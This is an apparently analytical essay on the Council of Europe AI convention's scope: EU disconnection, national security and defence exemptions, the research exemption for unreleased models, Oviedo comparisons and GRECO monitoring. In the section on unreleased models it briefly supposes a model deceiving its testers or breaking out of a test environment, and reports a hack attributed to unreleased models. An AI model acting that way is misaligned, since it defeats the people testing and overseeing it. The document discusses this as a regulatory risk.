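Under Article 27(2), Parties that are EU member states apply EU rules to one another on matters within the convention's scope, and so do other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause because states that already share a body of law apply that law between themselves instead of the treaty.

If French and German regulators disagreed about a Paris developer's chatbot, they would settle the matter under the AI Act, and neither could rely on the convention. The clause still requires that EU rules not undermine the convention's object and purpose, and that the convention apply in full between EU states and other Parties. So if the United Kingdom ratified, it could hold the EU to the convention itself.

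Because the EU joined alone, the part of the clause about member states has little effect for now. The clause's extension to other Parties could matter more. If the AI Act applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, they too will follow it in their dealings with the EU, however broad their declarations, and a developer in Oslo will be subject to the same law as one in Paris.

### The Swiss plan

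Switzerland plans to ratify the convention while asking little of companies. The government's plan, announced in February 2025, treats the convention as applying mainly to state bodies. It favours legal changes sector by sector and limits general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. For the rest, it proposes non-binding measures, including self-declarations by companies and solutions agreed within industries.

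Switzerland signed in March 2025 without filing a declaration, so it can still choose between applying the convention in full to private companies and taking other measures. The plan suggests it will take other measures. Full application would be possible, since the explanatory report accepts voluntary tools, but the government would have to show how self-declarations met each of the duties on documentation, testing and complaints, which it would not have to do if it took other measures.

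The choice also affects foreign companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. Under the announced plan, the treaty itself would probably add few binding duties to those they already have under Swiss data protection law. Parliament could still ask for more when it debates the legislation.

### Whether the declarations will widen

The drafters expect the approaches of Parties that have not chosen full application "to develop over time" as those Parties' regulation of the private sector evolves (explanatory report, paragraph 30), so they did not mean other measures to be permanent. Ævarsdóttir hoped that regular reports and pressure from other governments would speed this up. Under the treaty, the Parties are to consider the effects of declarations when they meet.

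The earlier record gives little support to that hope, because the AI convention does not cover companies by default, sets no expiry dates for exemptions and has no independent experts to question governments' choices. Its negotiators considered better tools, including an opt-out model that would have covered companies by default and an EU time limit that would have made exemptions lapse, much as reservations on private bribery do under the corruption convention. Option C in the December 2023 draft would have obliged governments to address risks from companies progressively, but the final text leaves only an expectation of gradual progress in a non-binding commentary.

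If states widen their declarations, they will probably do so after changing their domestic law, as under earlier treaties. Ukraine will probably be the first test. It must adopt the AI Act to join the EU, and it could then switch to full application with almost no extra effort. If it does, the switch will look like a success for the convention, but the main cause will be the EU's membership conditions.

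The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States all resisted the automatic inclusion of companies, so if they ratify they will probably choose other measures at first. They are less likely to change that choice later, because none of them faces pressure comparable to an application for EU membership. A change of government or a serious accident could lead any of them to pass a binding AI law, but a new declaration would then record a decision they had already made for other reasons.

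## National security and defence exemptions

The AI convention will probably not cover most of what a frontier developer does for armies and intelligence services, but selling to them does not exempt the developer's public products. Earlier Council of Europe treaties often let governments depart from particular duties for security reasons if they could justify it. The AI convention instead excludes security and defence activities from its scope, leaving other human rights law to determine whether they are justified.

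### Exceptions and exemptions

An exception leaves a treaty duty in place but lets a state depart from it for a stated reason, which the state may have to defend, while an exemption takes the activity out of the treaty. Suppose an intelligence service uses an AI system to pick out suspects from travel records. Under an exception, its government must be able to name a law that allows this and explain why the departure is necessary. Under an exemption, the treaty requires neither, although the country's constitution or another treaty may still require both.

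Article 9 of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, lets a state depart from the rules on data quality, sensitive data and people's access to their own records to protect state security, public safety or a few other interests. Domestic law must provide for the departure, which must also be "a necessary measure in a democratic society". Article 9 allows no departure from the duty to guard files against loss and unauthorised access, so that duty binds a secret service too. The necessity test comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Strasbourg court's judgments on surveillance also help in interpreting Article 9.

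The 2018 protocol keeps this approach but tightens it. Under Article 11 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*, as the protocol will amend it, an exception must also be proportionate and respect the essence of fundamental rights. For national security and defence, Article 11(3) lets governments stop the national data protection authority from investigating or ruling on processing, and keep the Parties' committee from evaluating their measures. Domestic law must still subject that processing to "independent and effective review and supervision", so a government that excludes its usual regulator needs another independent body to do the job.

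An exception can still be broad. In its declaration on data breaches, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, France asserts that its exemption for security and defence processing meets the tests in Article 11, but does not explain how.

Convention 108 also allows security exemptions, through the same Article 3 declarations that some states used to exclude private files. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*, eleven of the 55 Parties used these declarations to exclude security files or state secrets. Ten of the exclusions still stand: those of Andorra, Azerbaijan, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, Russia and Türkiye. Ireland's, the most open-ended, covers any data that the justice or defence minister considers the state keeps, or ever kept, to safeguard its security. Moldova narrowed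 its exclusion in 2014 by bringing criminal investigations back under the treaty. The eleventh state, Montenegro, withdrew its exclusion in 2011, five years after making it.

The other 44 Parties, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, filed no security exclusion, but they did not necessarily hold their secret services to a higher standard. Britain's Data Protection Act 1984 let a minister sign a certificate that settled conclusively whether national security required an exemption, and the government could treat this as an exception under Article 9. Britain could still be asked whether such an exemption was necessary, whereas Ireland had removed the files from the treaty.

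Five of the ten states with security exclusions (Andorra, Malta, Moldova, North Macedonia and Romania) have ratified the 2018 protocol, which abolishes the lists. They have therefore agreed to replace an exemption with an exception, whereas the AI convention's negotiators chose an exemption in 2024. The protocol had 34 ratifications in July 2026, four short of the number it needs to enter into force.

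The Council of Europe's convention on the *Prevention of Terrorism* (2005) contains a more limited exemption, for armed forces. Article 26(5) excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict if international humanitarian law governs it. It also excludes what a state's military forces do on official duty, to the extent that other international rules govern that. The exemption therefore applies only where other international law does, and it covers soldiers, not the firms that supply them.

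The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a third kind of clause, a right to refuse co-operation. Article 27 applies when two Parties have no other treaty on legal assistance. It lets a Party refuse a request if the Party considers that helping would be likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, but the Party must give reasons. Convention 108 allows a similar refusal when one data protection authority asks another for help. A refusal applies to a single request and does not change a government's domestic duties. The AI convention has little need for such a clause because it obliges Parties to exchange information only "as appropriate".

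### How the Strasbourg court treats security claims

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, so governments have had to defend secret surveillance before the European Court of Human Rights. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones, often without telling the people concerned. The government replied that the five could not show that they had been under surveillance. The court heard the complaint anyway, because otherwise secrecy would have protected the surveillance from any challenge, and it warned that states could destroy democracy on the ground of defending it.

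Germany nevertheless won. The court accepted supervision by a parliamentary board and an independent commission as adequate, though it considered control by a judge desirable in principle. The ruling's lasting effect was that governments may watch people in secret only if they provide effective guarantees against abuse.

The court applied that condition to mass surveillance on 25 May 2021, in two judgments on bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge numbers of messages and then searches them for names, addresses or other terms. Campaigners and journalists brought one of the cases, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The court found that the British system violated the right to privacy because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception, warrant applications did not state the categories of search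 term, and analysts needed no prior internal approval to use search terms linked to a particular person.

In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a Swedish court had authorised the interception beforehand, but the Strasbourg court still found a violation. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying some of the intercepted material, did not require officials to consider people's privacy before passing intelligence to foreign partners, and gave people no effective review afterwards.

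A later case, *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), concerned a private company's product. Russian law required messaging services to store users' messages and help the security service decrypt them. In 2017 the security service demanded information from Telegram that would let it read the messages of terrorism suspects. Telegram refused because it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. One of its users complained about the demand to the European Court of Human Rights, which held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would affect all users, not only the suspects. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia two years earlier, so the judgment had little prospect of changing Russian practice.

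The European Court of Human Rights usually lets governments decide what threatens national security. In *C.G. and Others v. Bulgaria* (2008), however, it found that Bulgaria had stretched "national security" beyond its natural meaning by expelling a man as a security threat when the only conduct it alleged was drug trafficking.

These judgments made governments add safeguards, mainly independent authorisation, clearer rules and some review afterwards. They placed few limits on the surveillance methods themselves. The court expressly allowed bulk interception in 2021 and gave states wide discretion to decide whether they needed it. It also found no violation in the way Britain received intelligence from foreign agencies.

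Review was also so slow that a frontier developer would have retired several generations of models before the final judgment. The Swedish complaint took almost thirteen years to reach that stage, and the British one took nearly eight, by which time Britain had replaced the law in question.

### What Articles 3(2) and 3(4) remove

Under Article 3(2) of the AI convention, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may still apply the convention to its intelligence services. The exemption comes "with the understanding" that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) goes further, automatically and unconditionally excluding matters relating to national defence, which "do not fall within the scope" of the convention.

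Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report settles three points about the security exemption:

- It applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so it can cover a company as well as a spy agency.
- It applies only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. A dual-use system, meaning one with both security and other uses, stays within the treaty for the other uses.
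- Ordinary police work stays within the treaty, including work against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

The rule about companies matters most to developers. Their contract work for a public authority normally comes under the whole convention, but the same work for an intelligence service can fall outside it altogether.

Paragraph 36 explains that the drafters took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, and that international law still covers military AI. The exclusion is wider than the armed-forces clause of the 2005 convention because it applies even where no other rules govern the activity, and because "matters relating to national defence" can include the work of suppliers as well as soldiers.

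| Clause | What it allows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 108, Article 9 | Departing from certain data protection rules | A domestic law, and necessity in a democratic society |
| 2018 protocol, Article 11 | The same, with more room for security and defence | Also proportionality, and independent review of security and defence processing |
| Convention 108, Article 3 | Excluding whole categories of files | A declaration |
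| 2005 terrorism convention, Article 26(5) | Leaving out the activities of armed forces | Other international law governs them |
| Budapest Convention, Article 27 | Refusing a request for help | The state considers its security or other essential interests at risk, and gives reasons |
| AI convention, Article 3(2) | Not applying the treaty to national security activities | An "understanding" that they respect international law and democratic institutions |
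| AI convention, Article 3(4) | Leaving out national defence | None |

The AI convention's exemption clauses most resemble the exclusion lists of Convention 108, but outsiders can learn less about how they are used. Under Convention 108, a government that wanted to exclude security files had to publish a declaration, so anyone can count those declarations. A Party to the AI convention need not announce that it is using Article 3(2), and its reports to the Conference of the Parties need not cover the activities it has exempted.

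The EU has joined the convention without its member states, and its founding treaties leave national security to each of them. French or German intelligence services would therefore probably have stayed beyond the convention's practical reach even without the national security exemption in Article 3(2).

### The critics and the reply

The strongest objections came in March 2024, as the negotiations ended. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), whose signatories included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19, called on governments "to unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". The European network of national human rights institutions warned that AI used for surveillance could threaten free movement, assembly, expression and equal treatment. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to be based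 in law, necessary and proportionate.

The conference of non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe also argued from the convention's purpose, which is to spell out how to respect existing rights when AI is used. If those rights already bind security services, the convention has no reason to exclude those services.

Ævarsdóttir, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, was stricter on security than on private companies and could not accept a full exemption. She pointed out that human rights treaties apply to military activities, despite the wording of the Statute, and that the 2018 protocol covers data processing for national security with limited exceptions. She thought the reference to human rights law in Article 3(2) did not change the nature of the exemption.

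In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly proposed deleting Article 3(4) and turning Article 3(2) into an exception. Under it, states could have restricted the convention only where activities were "necessary to protect" national security or defence interests. The proposal drew partly on an option in the December 2023 draft that referred to "essential" security interests. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty the next month with both clauses unchanged.

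Defenders reply that human rights law still applies, and the European Commission (2025) stressed that exempt security activities must be consistent with it. The explanatory report goes further and sets out a test close to the one in the 2018 protocol. It states that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate.

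The reply is correct but incomplete. *Klass* and its successors show that the test places some limits on states, but the convention would have added repeated risk assessment, documentation, testing before use and a domestic oversight body for AI, which human rights law does not require as directly. Those duties apply before anyone is harmed, whereas a complaint to Strasbourg normally comes afterwards, from someone who has reason to suspect that the state used an AI system against them.

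The reply is also weaker outside Europe. The United States, Japan and Israel have accepted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but not the procedure for individual complaints about breaches. They are not subject to any equivalent of the Strasbourg court, so the "understanding" in Article 3(2) would depend almost entirely on their own courts and parliaments.

Paragraph 32 keeps ordinary policing and the civilian uses of dual-use systems within the treaty, and *C.G.* shows that a court can reject an implausible national security claim. Critics therefore sometimes overstate their case. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, for example, warned that in tense times a government could define "almost anything" as relevant to national security. Governments can try this, and the weak point is that nobody has the power to make a binding ruling on such a claim under the AI convention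 itself.

### One model for the public and the military

A developer in a country that has ratified the convention might sell a chatbot to the public and adapt the same model for that country's government, with fewer refusals on military and intelligence subjects. The convention would treat each use separately.

| Use of the model | Provision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Article 3(1)(b) | Depends on the state's private-actor declaration |
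| Tax office answering taxpayers' questions | Article 3(1)(a) | The whole convention applies |
| Police investigating burglaries | Article 3(1)(a) | The whole convention applies |
| Intelligence service translating intercepted messages | Article 3(2) | The state need not apply the convention |
| Army planning operations | Article 3(4) | The convention does not apply |

The public and government versions of the model share most of their development. Training the common model is a dual-use activity, so the government could not treat all of it as exempt just because an army later became a customer. The extra training for the army could be exempt, along with any testing done only for that version. Shared testing is harder to classify. If intelligence officers discovered that their version could help sabotage a power grid, the convention would not require them to tell the developer. But if the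 developer knew that the public model had the same ability, it could not cite the secret contract to argue that the convention did not cover the public risk.

The scope of "matters relating to national defence" is uncertain. A defence ministry might use an AI model to screen job applicants or to help doctors in a military hospital. A narrow reading would keep these uses within the treaty as ordinary employment or medical work, while a broad reading would exempt them because everything the ministry does relates to defence. Governments will probably prefer the broad reading, because it spares them from separating the ministry's functions.

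### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in the United States shows what can happen when a government treats a general-purpose model as a security matter. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

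Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

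The United States has not ratified the AI convention, so the treaty did not apply. Ratification would have changed little. Military use of Claude in autonomous weapons would have been exempt as a defence matter under Article 3(4). Article 3(2) would have covered surveillance by intelligence agencies, requiring the government to respect only the human rights law that already bound it. The convention gives a developer no right to impose conditions on a military customer, and no protection if the customer punishes it for trying. For exempt uses, the limits Anthropic wanted could come only from a contract or domestic law.

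The designation would not have taken Claude's civilian versions out of the treaty either, since the exemption covers only activities related to national security. But a developer also influences the models it sells to the public when it retrains them, changes their safeguards or monitors their use, and Article 16 of the convention calls for repeated risk management of this kind. A government that saw such influence as a threat could use the same argument to claim that the developer's safety work on its general model was a security matter too. That would be a poor reading of paragraph 32, though other Parties could do little more than object.

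The case is better evidence of what a government may claim than of how the convention would work, because it involves one company and a state outside the treaty. It also shows that domestic courts can review a security claim even where a treaty would not apply. The California court examined whether the government's stated reason was the real one and found retaliation. A European developer could ask for similar scrutiny from the European Court of Human Rights, which protects companies' freedom of expression and requires a government that restricts it for national security to show that the restriction is necessary.

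## Models that have not been released

The AI convention excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". A frontier developer's strongest model may therefore fall outside the treaty for months, or permanently if the company never releases it. By contrast, the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention on biomedicine regulates research, and several of Europe's largest research countries did not join it.

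### Why internal models matter

Developers have long used models in-house before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Pistillo uses "internal deployment" to mean making a model available only within the company that built it. This can be temporary or permanent.

The gap between internal and public models now seems to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and people worried about safety may have been more willing to talk. But public results support the claim that the internal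 models are more powerful, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model read private code or start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Users, journalists and independent researchers find many of the faults in public products, but they never see internal models. Developers also use internal models to help build the next generation, so decisions that no outsider can examine affect what the public later gets.

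### What the exemption covers

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on an AI system until the system becomes available for use, but it does not exempt "testing or similar activities" that a developer runs in a way that could put human rights, democracy or the rule of law at risk. The exemption limits the whole convention, so it also benefits companies in a country such as Norway, which has promised to apply the convention in full.

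Negotiators argued over this clause until late in the talks. The Council of Europe's July 2023 draft exempted research unless developers "tested or otherwise used" the systems in risky ways. By December 2023 the Council had published several competing versions. One stated that research fell within the convention. Another applied the convention to research, with a provision that it would not prevent research that complied with domestic law. The final text dropped the words "otherwise used" and added the condition about availability.

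Mauricio Gibson, a British official, defended the result at a panel in December 2024. According to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), he said the clause does not exclude every form of research but creates "a limitation and a safeguard". He said the subject had drawn intense attention and that Britain had spent a lot of time on it so that researchers could continue work with implications for human rights if they had safeguards in place.

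The exception for testing depends on how a developer runs a test, so a dangerous model does not trigger it by itself. Asking a model on isolated computers how to make a nerve agent threatens nobody unless the answers get out. But letting an AI agent act freely on the open internet, or trying a persuasive chatbot on people who do not know about the trial, could itself interfere with someone's rights. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to unreleased models. If a break-in like that happened during a test, a government would struggle to argue that the test had no potential to interfere with rights.

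The exception is difficult to apply in advance. A government needs to know something about an experiment to tell whether it is risky enough to fall within the convention, but the duties to assess and document risks begin only once the convention applies. Kwon and Casper find the same circular problem in national AI laws, where regulators need information that they could compel only through regulation.

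It is also unclear whether training a model counts as an activity "similar" to testing. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists data collection, model building and testing as separate stages of a system's life, which suggests that training does not count. If so, a person whose private messages ended up in the training data would have to rely on data protection law, at least until the developer released the model.

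Paragraph 33 of the report adds that exempt research should still respect human rights law, domestic law and "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research". Medicine has detailed standards, which hospitals and journals enforce. AI developers have nothing as settled, so they can probably follow the paragraph by doing little more than obeying the law.

### What release changes

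When a developer releases a system, the exemption ends, and the convention also applies to part of the earlier work. Under paragraph 34, systems that result from exempt research "would need in principle to comply" with the convention, including in their design and development. Without this rule, a company could make every important decision during exempt research and then argue that the convention covered only the finished product. Some of those decisions, such as what data to train on, are hard to reverse later. According to the report, developers can deal with certain risks effectively only at the design stage.

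A developer that plans to release a model therefore has a reason to keep records from the start, if its government has turned the convention into duties for companies. The rule might also reach an internal model indirectly, because developers sometimes train a smaller public model on the answers of a larger private one, and that use of the larger model is part of the smaller one's development.

The rule in paragraph 34 has no effect on a model that its developer never releases. It also has a weaker basis than the exemption, which is in the treaty itself, because paragraph 34 is only commentary. If a developer were nearly undecided about releasing a model, the convention would add a small reason not to, but commercial pressure to sell access will usually matter far more.

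### A model that thousands of employees use

The convention does not define "made available for use". Its text therefore leaves open whether the phrase covers a new model that only the developer's employees can use, even if several thousand of them use it every day to write code, analyse experiments and draft documents.

On a release reading, the system is not available because the company has not supplied it to anyone else. The explanatory report gives this reading some support by treating "supply" and "making the systems available for use" as a single stage. Paragraph 34 also describes available systems as the outcome of research, which fits a product leaving the laboratory. Developers normally try new software on colleagues first, so the exemption would mean little if it lapsed as soon as a few of them started using it.

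If availability depends on use, the system became available when staff began using it for their ordinary work. Article 3(3) does not mention "public" or "market", and its French version is no narrower. Paragraph 5 of the report states that the convention does not expressly regulate the market aspects of AI, so a commercial launch would be an odd trigger for its duties. The report also distinguishes testing a system from making it available, and employees who rely on a model for their daily work are no longer just testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how existing rules might apply to internal models, likewise found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release.

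Negotiators may have deleted the words "otherwise used" to protect in-house use, or because a system in real use would no longer be exempt anyway. Stoyanova explains that published drafts are a supplementary means of interpreting a treaty, but nobody outside the talks can show which explanation is right without the governments' negotiating positions.

The two readings give different answers at only one stage of a model's life.

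| Stage | Release reading | Use reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before anyone uses the model | Exempt | Exempt |
| A small team tests it on isolated computers | Exempt | Exempt |
| A test could harm outsiders | Within the convention | Within the convention |
| Thousands of employees use it for AI research | Exempt | Within the convention |
| Paying customers get access | Within the convention | Within the convention |

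It matters that the use in the fourth row is research, because the exemption covers only research and development. If the personnel department used the same model to reject job applicants, that would be neither research nor development, and the convention should apply on both readings. The dispute is therefore mainly about using AI to build better AI, which Pistillo calls one of the most important and potentially concerning uses of internal models.

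The use reading seems better for staff-wide use, because it follows the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's purpose. It would still not bring every internal model under the convention, which applies only to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could argue that a coding assistant has no such potential, though this is harder to defend if the assistant can reach systems outside the company.

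No court will settle whether the convention covers unreleased models. The Conference of the Parties may suggest interpretations of legal terms, but these are not binding, so each government can choose the reading it prefers. The EU has given little guidance, since the European Commission's proposal for joining the convention only repeats the clause. Whether the AI Act covers internal use is also disputed. Legislators can address internal use directly, as California did in SB 53, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

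### What governments must still tell each other

The exemption applies "without prejudice" to two other articles, so both still apply to research. Article 13 calls on governments to set up supervised environments for testing AI systems, but no developer has to use one. The July 2023 draft was firmer, requiring each Party to provide a controlled environment whenever developers tested systems for research and innovation.

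Under Article 25(2) of the treaty (Council of Europe), Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts and in relation to the private sector". If a ministry learned that an unreleased model had deceived its testers or broken out of a test environment, it should consider warning the other Parties, even if the research was exempt from the treaty.

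However, a government can share only what it knows, and the convention does not oblige it to make companies report on exempt research. Parties with their own sources of information would have the most to share. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release by agreement with developers, and a country with a law like SB 53 would receive reports on internal use. Other parties might have nothing to share, and the words "as appropriate" would let even a well-informed government withhold a commercially sensitive finding.

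### How the Oviedo Convention treated research

The Oviedo Convention starts from the opposite assumption. Under Article 15, scientific research in biology and medicine may be carried out freely, subject to the convention's provisions and other laws that protect human beings. Article 16 sets the conditions for research on a person. There must be no comparably effective alternative to using people, the risks must not be disproportionate to the possible benefits, and the project's scientific merit and ethics must be independently examined first. Participants must give specific, documented consent, which they can withdraw at any time.

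A 2005 protocol on biomedical research set more detailed rules. Researchers must submit every project to an ethics committee in each country where the work takes place. If new findings emerge during the study, it must be reviewed to decide whether it should change or stop. Researchers must also report their results and take appropriate steps to publish them. Sponsors in a Party must also follow the protocol's principles when they run a study in a country that has not joined it.

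These duties apply regardless of who pays for the research or whether a product ever reaches patients. A drug company testing a compound it may later abandon has the same duties as a university hospital. Kwon and Casper draw a similar contrast between American medicine, where companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, and AI, where most rules take effect at release.

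The Oviedo model's consent requirement would be hard to apply to AI, because medical research has identifiable participants, whereas an internal AI model may endanger people who have no connection with the developer. Independent review before the work begins would transfer more easily, because it does not require knowing in advance who might be harmed.

### Who stayed out of Oviedo

About thirty states have ratified the Oviedo Convention, but the United Kingdom and Germany have not signed it, for nearly opposite reasons.

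The main obstacle for Britain was Article 18, which prohibits creating human embryos for research. British law has allowed this under licence since 1990. The convention lets a state make a reservation for a conflicting law already in force, so Britain could have joined and kept its rule. But the reservation would not have covered later laws, such as the 2015 legalisation of mitochondrial donation. This fertility treatment replaces faulty genetic material in an egg or embryo, and it arguably conflicts with the convention's ban on changes that pass to descendants.

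German critics thought the Oviedo Convention too permissive. Article 17 allows, in exceptional cases, research on people who cannot consent and will not benefit from it, if the risk and burden are minimal. Because doctors had experimented on patients and prisoners under the Nazis, many people in Germany found any such exception unacceptable. The convention sets only a minimum, so Germany could have ratified it and kept stricter rules, but opponents feared that the minimum would gradually weaken German law.

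Belgium has not signed either. The Netherlands, Sweden and Italy signed but never completed ratification, although Italy's parliament approved it in 2001. France ratified only in 2011, fourteen years after signing. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in the negotiations and could have signed, but none did. Among countries with large medical research sectors, the convention therefore binds France, Switzerland, Spain and Denmark, and few others. The research protocol has even fewer ratifications, about a dozen.

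People in countries outside the Oviedo Convention still had some protection. EU law has required ethical review and informed consent for drug trials since 2004, and Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Although Britain was not a Party to the Convention, the European Court of Human Rights referred to it in *Glass v. the United Kingdom* (2004), a case about a disabled boy whom doctors had treated against his mother's wishes.

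### Whether leaving research out wins states

Britain and Germany already regulated medical research at home. They stayed out of the Oviedo Convention because they objected to particular rules on embryos and on people who cannot consent. The AI convention has no such rules. If it had covered research, it would have applied the same general principles to earlier stages of work, and few national laws would have conflicted with them. Oviedo is therefore better evidence against detailed rules on morally divisive questions than against covering research.

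The commercial stakes are higher in AI, though, and governments that host developers might have resisted even general principles. Britain's effort to secure the exemption suggests that it cared about the point. Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed the AI convention but not Oviedo. The exemption, which removed most research from the convention's coverage, may have helped to win their signatures, but so may the free choice over private companies and the security clauses, and their effects cannot be separated. None of the four had ratified the convention by late October 2026.

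Governments could still add rules on research later, as they did with the research protocol to the Oviedo Convention. In the AI convention's preamble, the signatories recognise that further instruments may supplement the convention, and the Conference of the Parties can consider proposals. A protocol on internal models would bind only the states that ratified it, and most Parties to the Oviedo Convention never accepted its research protocol.

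## Who checks compliance, and what treaties achieve without enforcement

Under the AI convention, governments will review one another at a conference and appoint their own bodies to check compliance at home. No independent international experts will inspect a country or judge its record. Earlier Council of Europe treaties suggest that outside reviewers can get laws changed by returning repeatedly to the same government, though the changes take years and are often partial. The AI convention lacks most of the tools those reviewers used.

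### Who monitors the older treaties

*Evaluation of the Council of Europe's Monitoring Mechanisms* (Berrih and de Perthuis de Laillevault, 2022) sorted the organisation's monitoring bodies into three types: those made up of independent experts, those made up of government representatives, and those that pair a group of experts with a committee of governments. It judged that the bodies generally did their job, but found that the Committee of Ministers did too little about findings of non-compliance and that the Council kept creating new bodies under a "zero growth" budget. It did not study whether monitoring changed anything in the member states, so the evidence on results comes mainly from each body's own reports and from national laws.

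| Body | Who sits on it | What it can ask of a government |
|---|---|---|
| GRECO (corruption) | Delegates of 49 member states, who appoint expert teams | Written answers, a visit, and proof of reform after 18 months |
| GRETA (human trafficking) | Up to 15 independent experts | Written answers and a visit, followed by recommendations from a committee of governments |
| GREVIO (violence against women) | 10 to 15 independent experts | The same as GRETA |
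| Cybercrime Convention Committee (Budapest Convention) | Government representatives | Written answers on how it applies selected articles |
| European Committee of Social Rights (Social Charter) | 15 independent experts | Regular reports, and replies to complaints if the state accepts the procedure |
| Conference of the Parties (AI convention) | Government representatives | A report within two years, then periodic reports |

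### What GRECO's figures show

GRECO publishes the best figures on compliance. A state that joins either of the Council's two corruption conventions automatically becomes a member of GRECO, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and other states can join by invitation. The United States has been a member since 2000, so it has accepted GRECO's review without ratifying either convention. The AI convention does not allow this, because only Parties sit in its conference.

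A GRECO team sends a questionnaire, visits the country, meets officials and civil society groups, and drafts a report for all the members to adopt. The government has 18 months to act on the recommendations. GRECO rates each one as implemented satisfactorily, partly or not at all, and looks again at the unfinished ones after another 18 months. If a government responds very poorly, GRECO starts a special procedure that gradually increases the pressure on it.

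The Council of Europe reports that by the end of 2025 governments had fully or partly implemented 69.6% of GRECO's recommendations on central government in its fifth round of evaluations, up from 63% a year earlier. The figure for police and other law enforcement agencies was 77.2%. In the fourth round, which covered members of parliament, judges and prosecutors, the figure was almost 90%.

These figures overstate compliance because they include unfinished reforms. GRECO's *Anti-corruption trends, challenges and good practices in Europe & the United States* (2025) counts full and partial implementation separately. At the end of 2024, governments had fully implemented 59.1% of the fourth-round recommendations, partly implemented 28.8% and not implemented 12.2%. They had fully implemented only 47.2% of the recommendations on members of parliament, who have to vote for the rules that would restrain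 them.

The difference matters even more for individual countries. The table below uses fifth-round results from Agence Europe's *Council of Europe's anti-corruption group welcomes Finland's progress*, the British government's *GRECO UK 5th round addendum to the second compliance report*, eucrim's *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports* and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Group of States against Corruption (GRECO): released the 2025 General Activity Report*.

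| Country | Recommendations | Fully implemented | Partly | Not | Fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (2026) | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| United Kingdom (2025) | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 92% |
| Italy (2026) | 19 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 74% |
| Denmark (2025) | 14 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 21% |

None of the 13 fifth-round compliance reports published in 2024 by GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption monitoring body, found enough progress. Denmark had received its recommendations in 2019. Fourth-round reforms took up to nine years in some countries. Italy scores 74% on the headline measure after completing one reform.

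GRECO's clearest claim to have changed law concerns Swiss rules on political donations. In 2011 only two cantons had such rules. By 2024 seven enforced them, four more were preparing them, and Switzerland had a federal law as well. GRECO had addressed its recommendations only to the federal government. A popular initiative had also pressed the Swiss parliament to act, so GRECO was not the only cause.

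The ratings also show only whether a government adopted the rules GRECO asked for, not how much corruption there is. GRECO needs a government's permission to publish a report on it, though governments normally give permission. Even so, the record shows that persistent peer review can bring about reforms without any power to punish. GRECO works country by country and keeps each case open until it sees enough progress, as it also did with the private-bribery reservations that governments had to renew.

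### Independent experts and complaints

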